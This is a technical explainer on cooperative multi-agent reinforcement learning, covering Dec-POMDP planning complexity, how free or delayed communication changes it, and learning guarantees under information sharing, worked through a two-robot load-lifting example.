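# Communication and task complexity in multi-agent reinforcement learning

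## Why is a shared task hard for agents that cannot talk?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent takes an action, and the learning algorithm receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) involves several agents in one environment. In cooperative MARL, the agents share a single reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense.

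Agents with a common goal can still fail, because each one acts on its own incomplete view. For example, suppose two robots must lift a load that moves only if both lift in the same step. Each robot can lift, wait, turn left, turn right or scan. If both choose among these five actions at random, they lift together with probability 1/5 × 1/5, or once in 25 steps on average. If a third robot also had to lift, this would fall to once in 125 steps. Until the load first moves, the robots cannot learn from the reward that they need to lift together.

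The obvious remedy is a channel, which is any way for agents to send messages without directly changing the task's state. How much a channel helps depends on what makes the task hard and on what counts as making it easier.

### The Dec-POMDP

The usual mathematical model of such a task builds on two simpler ones. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single decision-maker sees the exact state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the single decision-maker sees only clues about the state. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) has several agents, each with its own clues. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, defined the model,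 and Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out in the form that learning researchers use. It has these components:

- **Agents.** Here, the two robots.
- **States**, with a probability for each starting state. To give the robots something to find out, put a latch on each end of the load. Each latch is open or shut with equal probability at the start and then stays as it is, which makes four states.
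- **Actions** for each agent. A joint action is one action from every agent, so the robots have 25 joint actions.
- **A transition function**, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- **A reward function**, which turns the state and the joint action into one number for the whole team. Say the team earns 1 point when both robots lift and both latches are open, loses half a point when any robot lifts and the load stays put, and otherwise gets 0.
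- **Observations** for each agent. Each robot reads only the latch on its own side.
- **An observation function**, which gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to. This is where sensor errors enter.
- **A horizon**, the number of steps before the task ends, or else a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to an action. The history matters because the latest observation alone may contain little information. Amato notes that policies which ignore the past can be arbitrarily worse than policies which use it.

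How much the agents can see varies from task to task. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, distinguish four levels of observability:

- **Individual observability:** each agent's own observation is compatible with only one state. Both robots can read both latches.
- **Collective observability:** the agents' combined observations are compatible with only one state. Each robot reads its own latch without error, so the two readings together settle the matter.
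- **Collective partial observability:** this is the general case, in which even the combined observations may leave several states possible. The robots' sensors sometimes misread.
- **Non-observability:** an agent receives the same observation whatever the state. The sensors are dead.

A Dec-POMDP with collective observability also goes by the name Dec-MDP. The latched load with perfect sensors is one.

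### Where the difficulty comes from

Hidden state is a problem even for an agent working alone. If a sensor is wrong one time in ten, a single reading of "open" leaves a 10 per cent chance that the latch is shut, and a second such reading cuts the chance to about 1 per cent. The agent therefore needs to remember past readings to act well, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two possible readings and three decisions to make, a robot can face seven different histories, which allows 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies if it has five available actions. With ten decisions it can face 1,023 histories.

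An agent with perfect sensors can still do badly at a shared task if it cannot tell what its teammate has seen. Suppose each robot lifts whenever its own latch is open. Both latches are open a quarter of the time, and the team then earns 1 point. Half the time exactly one is open, so one robot lifts alone and the team loses half a point. The average is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, the same as never lifting, and no other pair of local policies does better. A single controller who saw both latches would lift only when both were open and average 1/4 of a point per step, and the robots could match that if each sent the other one bit.

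Ties between equally good plans cause a related failure. If the robots could push the load left or right for the same reward, as long as both pushed the same way, each robot would estimate the same value for both directions. Amato points out that agents with correct values can then still choose badly, because an agent cannot tell from its values which of the best joint policies the other is following.

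Learning makes the task harder still, because each robot is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. If we ignore the latches and a robot's teammate lifts with probability *p*, lifting earns the robot *p* − (1 − *p*)/2 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one third. With a teammate that lifts nine times in ten, lifting earns 0.85 points on average. But a teammate that still acts at random lifts only one time in five, so lifting loses 0.2 points on average and the robot learns to stop. If both robots learn to stop, each lowers the other's average score from lifting even further, although lifting together is the best thing they could do.

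Researchers call this nonstationarity, or the moving target problem, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports that it gets worse the less agents know about one another's policies. An agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that this invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms. One of these algorithms, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the total reward to expect after each action. Amato reports that when several agents each run Q-learning separately, it is still unknown which assumptions would make it converge, and to what. Optimistic variants give less weight to bad outcomes, assuming that a teammate was just exploring. They suit the load without latches. With latches, a failed lift may be due to a teammate's mistake or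 a shut latch, and an optimistic robot cannot tell which.

The last difficulty is that the agents share one reward. Suppose a third robot spins in place while the other two lift. All three receive the same point, and in the standard set-up described in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the algorithm updates every agent as if all had contributed equally. *COSAC* (2026) calls the problem of attributing a shared reward to individual agents underdetermined. A common remedy is counterfactual credit, which measures how the outcome would change if one agent were removed and the others acted as before. The spinning robot then gets no credit. Each lifting robot gets 1.5 points, because without it the other would lift alone and the team would lose half a point instead of earning 1. The credits add up to three times what the team earned, which is acceptable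 in a training signal, but they do not show each robot's share of the reward.

A message about a latch directly addresses only one of these difficulties, which is that an agent doesn't know what its teammate has seen. It can also help with hidden state, because two noisy sensors are better than one. It does not stop a teammate from changing its behavior or divide the reward between the agents.

### Three meanings of "easier"

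Claims that communication makes a task easier can refer to three different quantities. Planning complexity is how the computation needed to find a good joint policy grows with the size of the task, when the planner already has a complete model of it. Sample complexity is how many interactions the agents need to learn a good joint policy when they start without that model. Observed training time is how long a given algorithm took to reach a certain score on a given task. Experimenters measure this when they train robots to lift loads together.

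A task can be easy to plan and hard to learn. Suppose a robot can release a load only by performing the right ten actions in order. A planner that has the model can work out the sequence from it. A learner without the model has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences to try, and gets no reward until it finds the right one. A task can also be easy to learn and hard to plan. A training algorithm that could see both latches would have only four states and 25 joint actions to try, a hundred combinations in all, and could estimate the tables from modest experience. It would still have to work out the best joint policy for robots that see one latch each, which is the original planning problem.

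Guarantees about planning also don't carry over to the learning algorithms people use. Given the model and a finite horizon, a computer with enough time can always find the best joint policy by trying every one. But Amato knows of no MARL algorithm that is guaranteed to converge to the global optimum when learning under partial observability.

Training time is even less closely tied to complexity results, which concern the worst case as tasks grow, whereas an experiment covers a few tasks of fixed size. Independent Q-learning, for example, has no general guarantee but can still perform well. Adding a channel may even make the best joint policy much easier to compute while making the robots take longer to find it. A robot that sends one of two messages with each action has ten combinations to choose from instead of five, and the messages are useless until the other robot has learned to respond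 to them.

### How hard is planning without messages?

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. Five of these classes matter for planning.

| Class | Which problems belong to it |
|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can solve in polynomial time: the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input's size |
| NP | Those whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given a suitable hint |
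| PSPACE | Those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | Those a computer can solve in exponential time |
| NEXP | Those whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time, given a hint that may itself be exponentially long |

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but no known method finds one much faster than trying every possible group. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem there.

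The planning problem is to decide whether, given the model, a horizon and a target, some joint policy reaches the target on average. This is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, provided that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without a finite horizon, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that this is already true for one agent. The difficulty added by decentralisation therefore shows only when the horizon is finite.

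A robot that cannot talk to its teammate cannot find its best action for each history separately, because that action depends on what its teammate would do after every history the teammate might have had. A central controller that received both robots' readings could find the best joint action for each history separately, working back from the last step. This makes its problem easier, even though it has far more policies to choose from. Over three decisions, the two robots with one latch reading each have 5¹⁴, about six billion, joint policies. The controller would have 25 joint actions and 21 possible histories, and so 25²¹ policies, a number with thirty digits. Amato offers the number of joint policies as an intuition for the difficulty, but this comparison shows that the number cannot fully explain it.

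The proof by Bernstein and colleagues relies on the agents being unable to share what they observe. It starts from a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete, which is to decide whether a set of tile types can cover a huge square grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. From this puzzle the proof builds a task for two agents. The environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own cell. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one valid tiling, for instance if the cells are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the cells are the same and the tiles differ. Since neither agent knows the other's cell, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has over a million cells, but the task lasts only about 40 steps, because a cell's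 position takes 20 bits to write down. If the agents could tell each other their cells, they would need only two tiles that fit those two places and would not have to solve the tiling puzzle.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows the same NEXP-hardness for Dec-MDPs with two or more agents, where the agents' pooled observations completely reveal the state. The problem is therefore this hard even without hidden state, as long as the information is divided among agents who cannot share it.

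The complexity classes form a chain, P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP, in which each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP. No one has proved that any two neighbours in the chain differ, and P versus NP was still open in December 2026. Since P is smaller than EXP, it is also smaller than NEXP, which proves that no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. The same conclusion would follow for POMDPs only if P and PSPACE differ, which is unproved.

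Bernstein and colleagues also expected the worst case to take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially, but this remains unproven. A result from October 2026 has a small bearing on the conjecture. An OpenAI proof refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve a central NP problem. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, then reported that the new method also speeds up the general procedure for solving problems without hints. For NEXP problems the saving is small relative to the exponent, and the bound stays doubly exponential.

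Pynadath and Tambe showed that free communication lowers the complexity of the planning problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Almost every complexity theorist would expect this to be a real drop, but nobody has proved that PSPACE and NEXP are different classes.

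## How much easier is planning when messages are free?

Free messages lower the two robots' planning problem from NEXP to PSPACE when the latch sensors can err. Pynadath and Tambe showed that if the sensors never err, free messages make the problem P-complete, so standard algorithms can solve it in polynomial time. Without messages, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if the sensors never err.

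### Why planning for silent agents is NEXP-complete

To show that the planning problem belongs to NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues use a joint policy as the hint, in the form of a table with one action for every history of every agent. The table is exponentially long because the number of histories multiplies with each step. Given the table, a computer can treat the team as one decision-maker with a fixed policy, calculate the probability of each state after each sequence of joint observations, and add up the expected reward. This takes exponential time, which NEXP allows.

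To show that nothing else in NEXP is harder, they use the tiling task. The main obstacle in building it is that the environment must check whether the two tiles clash, and for that it needs to know which cells it asked about. A task that stored both cells would need a separate state for every pair of cells. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 that is about a trillion states, whereas the puzzle's own description only has to give the number 1,024 and the matching rules. The proof works only if the task is not much larger than the puzzle. Bernstein and colleagues therefore built a task that stores almost nothing about the cells and makes the agents repeat them. For this grid it runs as follows:

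1. **Select (1 step).** The environment picks one binary digit of each agent's cell number at random, and stores its position and value.
2. **Generate (21 steps).** It draws the other digits at random and reveals each agent's cell number to that agent, digit by digit, without storing it.
3. **Query (1 step).** Each agent names a tile.
4. **Echo (20 steps).** Each agent repeats its cell number. The team loses a point if an agent gets its stored digit wrong. As the digits come in, a small automaton works out whether the cells are identical, adjacent or neither.
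5. **Test (1 step).** The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule that applies to those cells.

An agent does not know which of its digits the environment stored, so any false digit in the echo risks a penalty. The best possible total and the target are both zero, so any policy that risks a penalty fails. The agents also have to name their tiles before the echo reveals how their cells are related. They can therefore reach the target only if both answer from the same valid tiling.

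The first version of Bernstein and colleagues' paper, from 2000, proved hardness for two agents in general, but only for three or more when the pooled observations reveal the state. In that case some agent has to see the stored digits, and an agent that saw the digit from its own cell number could lie about the other digits. The later version extended the proof to two agents by showing each agent the digit stored from the *other* agent's cell number. An agent can then sometimes tell that the two cells differ, but adjacent cells always have some digits in common, so the agents still cannot get away with an inconsistent tiling.

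Complexity theorists had already seen a similar effect in interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power puts questions to a prover with unlimited power. If the checker can question two provers who cannot communicate with each other, it can verify any claim in NEXP, a result that Bernstein and colleagues connect to their own. With a single prover, it can verify only claims in PSPACE. Planning under hidden state falls into the same two classes, NEXP when agents are silent and PSPACE when they can share everything.

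### What a channel changes, case by case

The model that Pynadath and Tambe introduced in 2002 adds two things to a Dec-POMDP: a set of messages for each agent, and a cost for each message. At every step the agents observe, send messages, take in what the others sent, and only then act. Messages arrive at once and without errors. The model covers teams with no messages, teams whose messages may carry any price, and teams whose messages are free. Combined with the four levels of observability, this gives twelve cases. In each one, the planning problem is complete for the class shown:

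| | Each agent sees the state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations may leave doubt | No agent sees anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at any price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

In the first column, both robots can read both latches, so neither has anything to report. A plan is a table that gives a joint action for each state at each step, and each robot looks up its own action.

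In the last column, the robots' sensors don't work, so they again have nothing to report. A plan is then a fixed sequence of joint actions. Two agents with two actions each have four joint actions per step, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible plans over three steps. The number of plans still grows exponentially with the horizon, but the problem is in NP because each plan is short and a computer can check it quickly by tracking the probability of each state.

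Free messages lower the complexity class in the two middle columns, where the agents hold different pieces of information. Allowing messages at any price, as in the bottom row, does not lower the class, because this case includes channels so expensive that no agent would use them. A particular paid channel may still make its task easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) concluded in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding communication left the worst case unchanged in every class of problem they considered, which is consistent with the bottom row.

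The classes rank how hard it is to find the best available policy, and a class that is easier for the planner can be worse for the team. Pynadath and Tambe give the example of switching off all the sensors, which lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP but probably lowers the reward too. To see this with the latched load, reduce the penalty for a failed lift from a half to a fifth of a point:

- With dead sensors, the robots do best by always lifting, which earns 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/5 = 0.10 points per step on average.
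- With working sensors but no messages, each robot should lift when its own latch is open, which earns 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.15.
- With free messages, they lift only when both latches are open and earn 0.25.

Here the channel improves the result and also makes the best policy easier to find.

### Why the team should report everything

Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages are free and each agent can send its whole observation, no protocol does better than reporting every observation truthfully. The planner can therefore skip searching through every possible protocol for the best one. If it still had to do that search, free messages would not simplify planning much.

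The proof shows that a team that reports everything can imitate any other team. Suppose that under another protocol, robot 1 stays silent until it has read "open" twice and then sends "go", and robot 2 lifts when it receives "go". If both robots instead report all their readings, robot 2 can work out when robot 1 would have sent "go" and lift at exactly those moments. The team acts as it would have under the other protocol, so it earns the same reward.

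In longer exchanges, a message may depend on earlier ones, so each robot reconstructs the exchange from the beginning. The first readings determine what the first messages would have been, those messages and the second readings determine the second messages, and so on. This works even if the rival protocol includes codes, silences or lies, because the robots know its rules. The reporting team can therefore do at least as well as the rival team, and it may do better because it has more information.

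The argument assumes that messages are free, that the channel can carry a whole observation, and that the agents share a reward. If each message reduces the reward, a robot can send one only when its latch is open and let silence mean "shut", which conveys the same information at half the expected penalty. If the channel carries one bit and the sensor has four possible readings, the robot cannot report its whole observation. Agents with a shared reward have no reason to lie, but agents with different goals might.

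The messages don't have to be completely free, however. Pynadath and Tambe note that their results hold wherever full reporting is the best protocol. This would be the case, for example, if the robots' radio cost the same to run whether or not they used it.

### From a team to a single decision-maker

Once every agent reports everything, all of them have the same information when they act. The planner can therefore treat the team as a single controller whose actions are the team's joint actions and whose observations are the team's joint observations. The states and transition probabilities don't change, and the result is an ordinary POMDP, or an MDP if the joint observations reveal the state. Any policy for the controller is also a policy for the team, since each agent can look up the joint action and carry out its own part.

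This proves that the team's problem is no harder than a POMDP. A POMDP is the same problem with a team of one, so the two are equally hard, and planning with free messages is PSPACE-complete.

*Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) calls the resulting model a multiagent POMDP and requires its communication to be free of noise, costs and delays. Delays matter because if a robot's messages arrive one step late, it acts on a reading its teammate does not yet have. The two then no longer share all their information, so a single controller cannot replace them.

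The agents also need to follow the same plan. Even with identical information, they can choose different plans when several are equally good. A planner that works out one plan and gives it to both agents avoids this, as does a fixed rule for breaking ties.

### A worked count

Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and choose their first action before observing anything. Over three steps, each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. If the agents don't communicate, they have 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint policies.

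With full sharing, there are four possible joint observations per step and 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 joint histories. A policy assigns one of four joint actions to each history, so there are 4²¹ policies, or about 4.4 trillion. That is more than 200 million times as many as without sharing.

The planner can avoid searching that set by using backward induction, which starts at the last step. For each of the 16 histories that can lead there, it compares the four joint actions and keeps the best. It then does the same for the four histories at the second step, scoring each joint action by its immediate reward plus the already computed value of continuing optimally. Finally, it chooses the first joint action in the same way. This takes 64 + 16 + 4 = 84 comparisons.

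The figure of 84 applies when, as with the latches, the agents' actions do not affect the state or later observations. Otherwise the best joint action can also depend on past actions, so the planner has to treat histories with different past actions separately, which raises the number of histories from 21 to 273.

| | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Joint policies without messages | 16,384 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
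| Policies with full sharing | about 4.4 × 10¹² | about 2 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Comparisons with full sharing, if actions do not affect the future | 84 | 1,364 |
| Comparisons with full sharing, if they do | 1,092 | 279,620 |

Silent agents have far fewer policies, but the planner cannot choose their actions separately for each joint history. At the third step there are 16 joint histories, and agents that share can respond to each one differently. Two silent agents can each distinguish only four histories of their own, so the planner has eight individual choices to cover all 16 joint histories, and each choice applies in four of them.

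*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes a way to plan for one agent at a time anyway. The planner fixes one agent's policy, finds the other agent's best response, then swaps the roles and repeats. Each round solves an ordinary POMDP, although its states must include the fixed agent's observation history. The procedure stops when neither agent can improve the result alone, but the joint policy it finds may be much worse than the best one. Suppose the load has no latches and the planner starts with two robots that never lift. A robot that lifted alone would lose points, so the procedure stops at once with an average of 0, although lifting together would earn 1 point per step.

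Converting the problem into one with a single decision-maker also doesn't make it easy by itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that an exact conversion exists even for silent agents. The result is an MDP whose states are probability distributions over the hidden state and the agents' joint histories. At each step, the planner must choose a complete rule for each agent, with an action for every history that agent might have. At the fifth step of the example, each agent has 16 possible histories and so 2¹⁶ possible rules, which makes about 4.3 billion pairs. With free messages, the planner chooses among four joint actions for one history at a time.

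### What free messages leave hard

The planner must still consider exponentially many histories when the pooled observations leave doubt about the state. In the example with actions that affect the future, ten steps take about 290 billion comparisons, and each further step multiplies the number by 16. Memory is less of a problem, because a computer can explore the histories one branch at a time and discard each branch after computing its value. This is why the problem is in PSPACE even though no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

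If the pooled observations reveal the state, the planner no longer needs the histories, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. The latched load has four states and 25 joint actions, so with perfect sensors and free messages, planning 20 steps ahead takes 4 × 25 × 20 = 2,000 comparisons. Doubling the horizon only doubles the work. But a load with 20 latches has over a million states, and Pynadath and Tambe warn that an algorithm polynomial in the number of states may still be impractical.

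More agents also mean more joint actions. Twelve agents with two actions each have 2¹² = 4,096 joint actions, and the model has to include a list of what each one does in each state. The complexity classes don't reflect this growth because they measure work relative to the size of that list. Amato describes methods that avoid checking every joint action. Some split the team's value into terms that each involve only a few agents. Others choose actions one agent at a time, which reduces the options to consider from 4,096 to 24, but each agent's choice then depends on those made before it.

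Symmetry between agents can make planning easier even without messages. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, consider interchangeable agents, for which only the number following each policy matters. Over two steps, an agent with two actions and two observations has eight policies. Twelve such agents have 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint policies, but there are only 50,388 possible combinations of how many agents follow each policy. Tracking only these counts makes the work grow polynomially with the number of agents, for a fixed horizon and a fixed number of groups of interchangeable agents. The number of policies still explodes as the horizon grows.

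All the classes describe worst cases, so a particular silent team may have an easy problem. Goldman and Zilberstein identified decentralised problems with complexities ranging from NEXP down to P. In some of these, the agents work towards set goals and neither agent affects the other's part of the state or its observations. They gave two algorithms that solve useful classes of such goal-directed problems in polynomial time. Free messages may raise the reward for a team with one of these problems, but planning was already tractable without them.

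If the agents' combined observations reveal the state, free messages lower the complexity of planning from NEXP to P. This reduction is proven because, by the time hierarchy theorem, computers given sufficiently more time can solve more problems. If the state remains uncertain, the complexity falls only to PSPACE, and no one has proved that PSPACE is smaller than NEXP.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) quantifies the small saving that followed from the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. If a computer can check a hint in *t* steps, it can now solve the problem without the hint in about 2 to the power of *t*/√(log *t*) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The obvious method takes about 2 to the power of *t* steps. For a NEXP problem with *t* = 2¹⁰⁰, the exponent is divided by about ten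 but is still enormous.

Every comparison in these counts also uses the task's transition and observation probabilities. A planner has them from the start, but agents that learn from experience do not.

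## Can agents that share information learn efficiently?

Few real channels are strictly free. If messages arrive even one step late, a single controller can replace the team only if it picks rules for how each agent acts on its own information, rather than joint actions. Control theorists developed this idea for planning, and learning researchers later applied it to tasks whose probabilities are unknown in advance.

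### A coordinator that sees only what everyone knows

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, divide the agents' knowledge into common information, which all the agents know at a given step, and private information, which is whatever else each agent knows. They then imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information. Because the coordinator doesn't know what a robot has just read, it gives the robot a rule, called a prescription, rather than a direct order. The robot applies the rule, such as "lift if your latch is open, otherwise wait", to its own private information.

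The robots don't need an actual coordinator, because each one sees everything the coordinator would see and can do the same calculation to find both rules. Each robot then knows how its teammate will turn a reading into an action, even though it doesn't know the reading. Conversely, once the common information is fixed, any joint policy reduces to one rule per agent, which a coordinator could choose. The best coordinator is therefore exactly as good as the best joint policy.

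The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the task's state and all the private information, the actions are sets of rules, and the observations are the new information the agents share at each step. The coordinator uses these observations to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state.

In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two agents each see one common bit and one private bit, and choose between two actions. Each agent has 16 possible policies, so a direct search compares 256 pairs. The coordinator handles the two values of the common bit separately and compares 16 pairs of rules for each, or 32 in all.

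### Two robots with one step of delay

To make the delay matter, let each latch on the load flip with probability 1/10 between steps. The sensors are perfect, but each reading reaches the other robot one step late. Each robot either lifts or waits, and as before, the team earns 1 point for a successful lift and loses half a point for a failed one.

At each step the robots both know where the latches were one step ago, and each also knows where its own latch is now. The coordinator works out the best pair of rules for each case:

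| Latches one step ago | Best rule for each robot | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | Lift if your latch is open now | 0.81 − 0.18 × 1/2 = 0.72 |
| One open, one shut | Wait | 0 |
| Both shut | Wait | 0 |

If both latches were open, both are still open with probability 0.81, and exactly one is open with probability 0.18. If only one was open, lifting would lose 0.32 points on average, so the robots should wait. Both latches are open a quarter of the time, so the team averages 0.18 points per step once the first messages arrive. It would average 0.25 with instant messages and 0 with no messages.

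The coordinator compares 16 pairs of rules in each of four cases, which makes 64 comparisons. Without the coordinator, each robot's policy would need an action for each of eight situations, and a direct search would compare 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of policies.

If the sensors can err, the robots can no longer determine where the latches were, so the coordinator keeps a belief over the four states instead. This belief is enough with one step of delay, because the only private information is each robot's newest reading, and the state determines how likely each reading is. With two steps of delay, the belief must also cover the readings and actions that the robots have not yet shared.

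### What the observations have to reveal

Turning the team into a coordinator does not make the problem easy, since a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, looked for conditions under which planning and learning become tractable. One of them is the observability condition, which requires that for any two beliefs *b* and *b*′ about the state,

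‖Oᵀ*b* − Oᵀ*b*′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖*b* − *b*′‖₁

Here O is the table that gives the probability of each joint observation in each state, and Oᵀ*b* is the distribution of observations that an agent with belief *b* should expect. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Two different beliefs must therefore predict different observations, and those predictions must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do, with γ = 1 for perfect sensors.

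For the load, suppose each sensor is wrong one time in ten. Take two beliefs, one that the latches match, with both open and both shut equally likely, and one that they differ, with the two possibilities again equally likely. The distance between these beliefs is 2, the maximum. The two readings match with probability 0.82 under the first belief and 0.18 under the second, so the predictions are 1.28 apart. The ratio is 1.28/2 = 0.64, and no other pair of beliefs gives a lower one, so γ = 0.64.

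A single robot's sensor reads "open" half the time under both beliefs, so it gives γ = 0. Liu and Zhang apply the condition to the joint observations, so a team can meet it even if no member could alone.

### Why sharing and good sensors must come together

Most of Liu and Zhang's results concern a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. This is a weaker goal than the best joint policy, which they call the team optimum. For example, two robots that never lift are in equilibrium, because neither can improve the result by lifting alone.

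Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the team has only information sharing or only observability. Sharing alone is not enough because a team that shares everything is equivalent to a single decision-maker with hidden state, and its observations can be arbitrarily ambiguous. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that planning for such a decision-maker is PSPACE-hard even if a fixed error is acceptable.

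Observability alone is not enough for efficient learning. Any hard POMDP can be extended with a second agent that sees the exact state but cannot communicate or affect the task. The joint observations then reveal the full state, so γ = 1, but the first agent still faces the original POMDP and must solve it in any equilibrium.

### Beliefs that do not depend on past policies

Liu and Zhang also assume that the common information alone determines what the coordinator should believe, whichever policies the agents followed earlier. This can fail when agents share their actions but not their readings, because the right belief can then depend on the rule behind an action. For example, a teammate who knows that a robot lifted can infer that its latch was open if the robot's rule was to lift only then, but learns nothing about the latch if the rule was always to lift.

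That is a problem for backward induction, which starts at the last step, before the planner has chosen any earlier rules. Nayyar and colleagues avoid it by planning for every belief the coordinator might hold, but there are infinitely many of these. Liu and Zhang instead plan for every possible value of the common information, and there are finitely many of those. Their assumption holds with one step of delay, because the robots eventually share the reading behind each action, and the action gives no further information about the latch.

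The set is finite but very large. Liu and Zhang's exact planner takes time proportional to the number of possible shared histories, multiplied by a polynomial that includes the number of possible private histories. If the agents remember everything they have seen and done, the product of these two numbers at step *h* is at least (OA)^(*h*−1), where O and A now count the joint observations and joint actions. Sharing more doesn't lower this bound, because it only moves histories from the private count to the shared one. The two robots with all five actions have 4 × 25 = 100 combinations per step, so by the tenth step the product is at least 10¹⁸.

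### Keeping only recent information

To avoid this growth, the planner has to discard old actions and observations. Golowich and colleagues showed that under observability it can do so safely, whatever the task's transition probabilities. Suppose one observer starts with the correct belief and another starts by treating all S states as equally likely. After both see the same actions and observations for *t* steps, the expected distance between their beliefs is at most S(1 − γ⁴)^*t*, which shrinks exponentially with *t*.

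For the load, with four states and γ = 0.64, the bound falls below 0.01 after 33 steps, and about 25 more steps reduce it by another factor of 100. A planner that uses only the recent past therefore loses little, and the window it needs grows only logarithmically with the horizon and the required accuracy.

For a single agent, this gives a planner that comes within ε of the best possible reward in time H(OA)^(*C* log(SH/ε)/γ⁴), where H is the horizon and *C* is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial for a fixed γ. When *n* is 1,000, *n* to the power of log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Golowich and colleagues wrote that the problem had been open even for a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random one otherwise. They also argue that observability is a reasonable assumption, because a designer can often add better sensors but usually can't change how the environment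 behaves.

Liu and Zhang apply the same idea to the common information. Their planner keeps a compressed version of it, which is a window of recent information for the standard sharing patterns. Over H steps, errors in predicting the reward are multiplied by about 2H, and errors in predicting what the agents will share next are multiplied by H². Old information fades exponentially, so a slightly longer window is enough to offset the factor of H². The errors need to be small only on average over the histories that occur. Requiring a small error for every history, including those that almost never occur, could bring back the exponential growth.

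These are worst-case bounds, and they don't make the method practical. A window of 33 steps still allows 100³³ = 10⁶⁶ histories for the two robots. The exponent also rises steeply as sensors get worse, since halving γ multiplies it by 16.

### From planning to learning

A learner has to estimate the coordinator's beliefs from experience. Liu and Zhang's algorithm estimates how likely each private reading is after a given shared history, and what the agents observe next after each action. From these estimates it can calculate the effect of any rule, so it does not have to try every rule after every recent shared history. An agent with ten possible readings and five actions has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, rules, but only 50 combinations of reading and action. The algorithm needs every agent's private readings to make the estimates, so training is centralised.

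With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium for a team with a shared reward. Both its running time and the number of samples it needs are at most

(AO)^(*C*γ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(γε))) × log(1/δ)

This was the first guarantee to limit both samples and computation in this way for several agents learning under partial observability. But A and O count joint actions and joint observations, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five actions and two readings, AO is 100 for two robots and 10¹⁰ for ten.

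### Which sharing patterns qualify

The guarantee covers five patterns. In each one, the designer fixes in advance what the agents share and when.

| Pattern | What everyone knows | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | All readings and actions so far | Nothing |
| One-step delay | All readings and actions up to the previous step | Each agent's newest reading |
| One-way delay | Agent 1's readings at once, agent 2's one step late, and all past actions | Agent 2's newest reading |
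| One agent controls the state | That agent's readings and actions at once, the other's readings after *d* steps | The other agent's last *d* readings |
| No agent controls the state | All readings after *d* steps | Each agent's last *d* readings |

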